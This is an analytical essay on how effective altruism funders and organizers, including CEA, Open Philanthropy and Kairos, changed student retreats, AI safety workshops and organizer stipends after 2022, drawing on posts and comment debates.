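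Taken literally, this range means that a dollar spent on GCP could do anywhere from a tenth to ten times as much good as a dollar spent on SPAR. Kairos gave no figures for either program, and it was advertising for someone to run GCP in the same announcement. Kairos could have let the workshops end, so its decision to take them on is better evidence than the comparison.

The cost per participant isn't public either, but it can be roughly estimated. The six workshops planned for 2025 would have 120 to 210 places in total, at 20 to 35 students each. If Open Philanthropy's $496,000 grant from November 2024 paid for exactly those workshops, each place cost between about $2,400 and $4,100, well above the $1,573 for CEA's expensive retreats. The true figure would be lower if the grant was meant to last longer than a year, and higher if GCP had other funders.

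GCP could learn more than a local group can, because it has more applicants than places. One commenter on the Fieldbuilding Blog's post suggested choosing a pool of suitable applicants, admitting some of them at random, and later comparing them with the rest. This would remove the bias that comes from organizers picking the people most likely to succeed. But if 10 percent of the students admitted and 5 percent of those turned away later made a major career change, a comparison with 200 students in each group would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Admitting 200 students would take at least about a year of workshops.

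## What did funders and organizers change after 2022, and why?

Open Philanthropy closed its grant program for university groups in 2025, but it still valued the groups and kept paying for retreats through other organizations. By then, some students and organizers had complained that retreats pushed newcomers into beliefs they hadn't examined, and some that paying students and flying them to events looked bad. Open Philanthropy acted on part of the second complaint by ending stipends for undergraduates. Its other changes were mostly administrative, because it no longer wanted to run a small-grants program itself.

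### Do retreats make students believe things too quickly?

The fullest criticism of retreats came from a student who had just resigned as president of Columbia's EA group. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) described how, three months after getting involved, he went to San Francisco for an EA Global conference and then a retreat for longtermist community builders. People at the retreat kept discussing ideas he knew nothing about. After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his mind too much, but almost everyone told him AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. Months later, after rereading some criticisms of EA, he decided he had been "duped."

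Banerjee thought retreats "disable people's epistemic immune system" because newcomers in an unfamiliar place don't want to stand out by disagreeing with the hosts. They also can't check what they hear, because the event is meant for talking to people rather than reading counterarguments alone. By the time they can look things up at home, they already believe the claims strongly.

Levin had described much the same process as an advantage, because it helped students act on arguments they already accepted. Banerjee thought it made them accept arguments they hadn't checked. Both could be right about different students, in which case a retreat would suit someone who has thought about the arguments for a year better than someone who has just finished an introductory fellowship.

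Banerjee thought retreats only partly explained why so many committed members ended up working on AI safety. The fellowship he knew covered charities and animals first, then existential risk, longtermism and AI. Students who liked the later weeks stayed, and students who liked only the earlier ones often concluded that EA had no place for them. A group can come to agree about AI this way even if nobody changes their mind.

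Two of Banerjee's admissions weaken his case against retreats. He suspected he was overestimating how much the people running fellowships influenced anyone, since the most committed members mostly had similar views already. He had also run a retreat for new members from four universities that didn't convince any of them to take EA seriously, and he felt at the time that he had failed.

He mentioned GCP only once. When two of the five students in his fellowship group named AI safety as the most pressing problem, he urged them to apply to conferences, GCP workshops and advanced courses, although neither had any background in AI. He didn't follow up with the other three. He was criticizing how groups chose people to send to GCP, and didn't discuss what happened to them there.

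Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, agreed with much of this. She apologized to Banerjee, who had attended one of CEA's summits, and said that one of the most common reasons CEA turned groups down was that their organizers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments. She had given a conference talk on the subject. *Potential pitfalls in university EA community building*, which seems to be the written version, warned that overly zealous groups can drive away talented people.

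But McCurdy didn't accept that retreats work mainly by weakening people's judgment. Like Levin, she valued the time retreats give students to think and the company of people who already act on EA ideas. She did call retreats "high-variance." Her first few were intense and often made her feel she didn't belong, and she was glad to have another community to return to. Neither she nor Banerjee offered data on how often retreats go wrong.

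William MacAskill, one of the founders of EA, suggested in a comment that groups have an incentive to produce this kind of agreement, because it's much easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He mainly suggested that AI safety should have its own movement, separate from EA. Another commenter objected that people who had come to AI safety through EA's principles shouldn't be pushed out of it. Funding and support for student groups later split between AI safety and EA, roughly as MacAskill had proposed.

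On August 24, 2023, less than three weeks after Banerjee's post, Levin said he no longer endorsed his own argument for retreats. He now thought university groups should mostly help people learn a lot and get very good at things the world needs, through discussion and working together on campus. He changed his mind partly because of what had worked for Harvard's AI safety group and partly because he saw some merit in Banerjee's criticism. He also said retreats were more costly than he had realized.

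Levin still thought groups should consider residential events if they had the capacity. He wanted each event to have a specific audience and a reason to expect it would help them. His example was an event where people interested in AI policy who hadn't spent time in Washington could meet people who work there. He preferred to call such events workshops.

GCP was moving in the same direction, with 2024 grants for workshops on AI and biotechnology, but there is no evidence that Levin or Banerjee influenced it. Setting the subject in advance addresses Levin's concern more than Banerjee's. Students at an AI safety workshop know beforehand what people will try to convince them of, but they still spend three days with confident people and have little time to check what they hear. Assigned reading could help if it includes good counterarguments.

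### How the spending looked

Complaints about money had started earlier. In April 2022, Rosenfeld (2022) wrote in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* that he had recently been defending EA's spending more often than its ideas. People, including some committed group members, asked him whether sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend could really be the best use of charitable money. He feared that the students most put off would be the altruistic ones EA wanted.

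Rosenfeld also worried about the effect on students who stayed. A freshman who can get a salary and free flights by starting a longtermist group has little reason to look hard for flaws in longtermism. He had met several organizers who weren't convinced of it but pursued the funding anyway. Still, he thought most of the spending, including on retreats, was probably worthwhile. He suggested, among other things, that groups publish rough cost-benefit estimates for their retreats.

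Some readers, by contrast, found frugality off-putting. One said that when he first got involved, EA's reluctance to pay for things like retreats made him doubt that people took their ideals seriously. Ben West said that when he was hiring, far more candidates asked why the pay wasn't higher than why it was so high. But job applicants at EA organizations are a poor guide to how undergraduates react when they hear that a student club's president gets a salary.

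Some of the free spending also ended because the movement lost a major donor. Sam Bankman-Fried had pledged billions of dollars, but his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. By the following summer, CEA had less money available and was turning down organizers it would have liked to support.

### What happened to CEA's organizer retreats?

CEA kept running retreats for organizers for more than a year after these criticisms. It had held a summit in May 2023, just before EA Global London, mostly for experienced organizers from established groups. Attendees rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.68 out of 10 on average, which CEA considered low for such an event. CEA thought it had been unclear about who the summit was for and had given attendee-led sessions too little structure. It still believed the summit had led to useful coordination, including a workshop for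 AI safety organizers.

The next retreat, the University Group Organizer Retreat, took place near Oxford on January 5–8, 2024, and CEA offered to pay for travel, room and board. Thirty-seven organizers came. In its review that October, CEA reported strongly positive feedback and a few concrete results, such as a joint event between UK universities and a research collaboration with the computer scientist David Bau. CEA also said retreats were among the most expensive and time-consuming things it did.

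CEA then decided not to hold the retreat the following winter. The announcement probably dates from late 2024, since CEA was recruiting at the time for a strategy lead job it had advertised that October. CEA had fewer than three full-time staff for university groups and wanted them to focus on mentoring, hiring and grantmaking. It called the retreat "relatively valuable" but thought other work would do more to help organizers run better groups.

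This choice is easy to understand because CEA's mentorship program reached 189 organizers in 34 countries in 2024, about five times as many as the January retreat. CEA also said it spent more on retreats than on reimbursing mentors. But mentoring takes a lot of staff time too, and CEA did not publish a comparison of what each program achieved.

CEA still held a retreat in August 2024 for organizers at the American universities in a small pilot program, and attendees rated it 9.5 out of 10. It was also considering moving the main retreat to the summer, when organizers could use it to plan the coming year. Canceling the winter retreat was the closest an institution came in this period to acting on doubts about retreats, but CEA's doubts were about cost and staff time, and it didn't mention Banerjee's worry about pressure.

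### Open Philanthropy's December 2024 decision

On December 10, 2024, *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose 2024) announced that the University Organizer Fellowship would stop taking applications from EA groups at the end of the month. CEA would take on those groups again. AI safety groups could still apply, but new undergraduate applicants could no longer get stipends for running any kind of group. Open Philanthropy would still fund AI safety groups' expenses, explicitly including retreats, and people who worked on such groups full-time. In January 2025, Rose added that graduate students could still get stipends.

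Rose said the handover to CEA was about who could do the job well. Open Philanthropy's portfolio was growing, and grants to student groups take a lot of work for the money involved. CEA already mentored organizers and knew more about what was happening on campuses. Good Ventures had also become interested in focusing on fewer things, but Rose said it hadn't made the handover decision and wasn't abandoning EA student groups.

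Ending the stipends had more to do with how they looked to others, and Rose called it a difficult decision. Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded and found that stipends "substantively" increased their motivation, hours and how effective they thought they were. Some couldn't have organized at all without the money. But organizers reported that other students often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and some organizers were reluctant to mention them. Rose thought organizers already had enough unusual ideas to explain, and referred readers to the 2022 post by Rosenfeld, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy.

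These findings partly contradict Banerjee's guess that pay made little difference to how hard organizers worked, and they support his suspicion that paying them looked strange on campus. However, the people who reported the benefits were being paid, and Rose published no figures.

According to Rose, neither change meant that Open Philanthropy thought less of student groups. It still believed, based on older data and more recent evaluations, that they led noticeably more graduates into jobs where they could do a lot of good. Its later spending on AI safety groups supports Rose's account. There is less evidence for EA groups, since Rose didn't say how much money CEA would get to replace the fellowship.

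The new arrangement was also stricter for EA groups. CEA would pay for things like snacks, banners and retreats, but it set amounts for particular expenses, whereas Open Philanthropy had let groups decide. CEA had no immediate plans to pay part-time organizers.

### Was it a mistake to end the stipends?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, argued that if stipends are cost-effective, giving them up to look frugal makes it more expensive to do the same amount of good. In his view, it would also put organizers in the awkward position of teaching students to judge spending by its results while their own funder had turned down good spending because students might find it strange. He expected giving up stipends to hurt EA's reputation more in the long run than paying them, because people respect those who stick to their principles.

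Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular, because if Open Philanthropy believed that stipends did more harm than good after counting their effect on reputation, dropping them was the cost-effective choice. Habryka answered that some ways of counting reputation are close to deception, particularly when you are trying not to alienate the people you are supposed to be teaching.

Another commenter, David T, questioned whether the stipends had ever been cost-effective. His is the better reply, because a stipend pays for all of an organizer's hours, including those they would have worked for free. Suppose a student who would have volunteered eight hours a week works ten for $24 an hour, about the middle of Open Philanthropy's range. The two extra hours cost $120 each. Habryka said Open Philanthropy staff used to tell him that university groups were among their best grants, but that could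 be true of the groups overall without being true of stipends for undergraduates who would have run them anyway. CEA had stopped guaranteeing stipends to new groups' organizers in late 2023 because it thought the money could do more elsewhere.

Funding matters more to students who can't afford to volunteer. An organizer who ran a group alone told CEA that a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy was the most important thing that let them start it, because they would probably have needed a job otherwise. Banerjee had proposed stipends based on need, and several commenters made similar suggestions in 2024. Need-based stipends would probably have kept much of the benefit for less money, but McCurdy had said in 2023 that need was hard to track. Rose didn't say whether Open Philanthropy had considered them.

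### Kairos takes over the AI safety groups

Open Philanthropy kept funding the AI safety groups in December 2024 because nobody else was clearly ready to fund them. By the summer of 2025, it thought Kairos was ready to do so, and it closed the rest of its university program. It gave much the same reason as before, that organizers do better with more active support than a grantmaker can offer.

When AI safety organizers asked for help, CEA tried including them in its mentoring, then hired people to do this work. It spun them off as Kairos in 2024 so that its own team could concentrate on EA groups. That October, Open Philanthropy gave Kairos $886,285 for advising, mentorship, residencies and workshops for AI safety groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. Open Philanthropy was therefore paying for more events for organizers two months before it stopped paying undergraduates.

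By autumn 2025, Kairos had given AI safety groups more than $1.4 million through its Pathfinder Fellowship, which also pairs organizers with mentors. It was also running OASIS, a series of workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area that are effectively retreats for organizers from top universities. CAIAC, a student AI safety group, attended one in August 2025 and listed among the speakers Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who had approved GCP's first grant four years earlier.

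### GCP since the handover

GCP's leaders left for other jobs in late 2025, and Kairos took over the workshops. Topaz expected the workshops to resume in March or April 2026 and advertised for a director, who would also run OASIS. The first known workshop after the pause was scheduled for June 19–22 in Oxford, though there may have been an earlier one. Kairos doesn't seem to have announced who became director. Later in 2026 it advertised for a GCP program manager to create new workshops and a generalist to handle logistics.

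By then Kairos had far more money. It announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, about 30 times the total of Open Philanthropy's three known grants to GCP. The money also has to pay for its research program, student groups, a new incubator and several other projects, and Kairos didn't say how much would go to workshops. It expected to run six in-person workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. GCP had planned six for the whole of 2025, but some of Kairos's workshops may be for organizers or other audiences.

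Kairos now considers short in-person workshops among the most effective ways of bringing people into AI safety. It thinks they work especially well for people who already know about the field but haven't yet moved into it full-time. If Banerjee was right about the risk to newcomers, these people are also at less risk. Kairos plans more workshops for mid-career people and for those interested in biosecurity.

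The evidence Kairos gave covers all of its programs together. It used an AI agent to look up what past participants were doing, had staff check the results, and found about 80 people in full-time jobs at AI safety organizations. Kairos believes a large share of them wouldn't be there without its help. But it had been running GCP for less than a year, so few of the 80 are likely to have attended workshops it ran itself.

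In the same announcement, Kairos said it wanted to start student groups at more top universities, pay regional organizers to support several groups at once, and set up residences where organizers can learn from each other, much as GCP did in Oxford in 2021. Kairos thanked Bergal and the Capacity Building team for pushing it to be ambitious and for substantially shaping this strategy.

One commenter warned that Kairos was starting too many things at once. Another asked whether training more safety researchers might help AI companies move faster. This commenter wanted a serious effort to encourage people to quit if they came to think their work was making things worse. An organizer of an AI safety group replied that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome and helps them think about questions like whether to work at an AI company. The second commenter wasn't satisfied, and doubted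 that the field had a good record of persuading people to leave.
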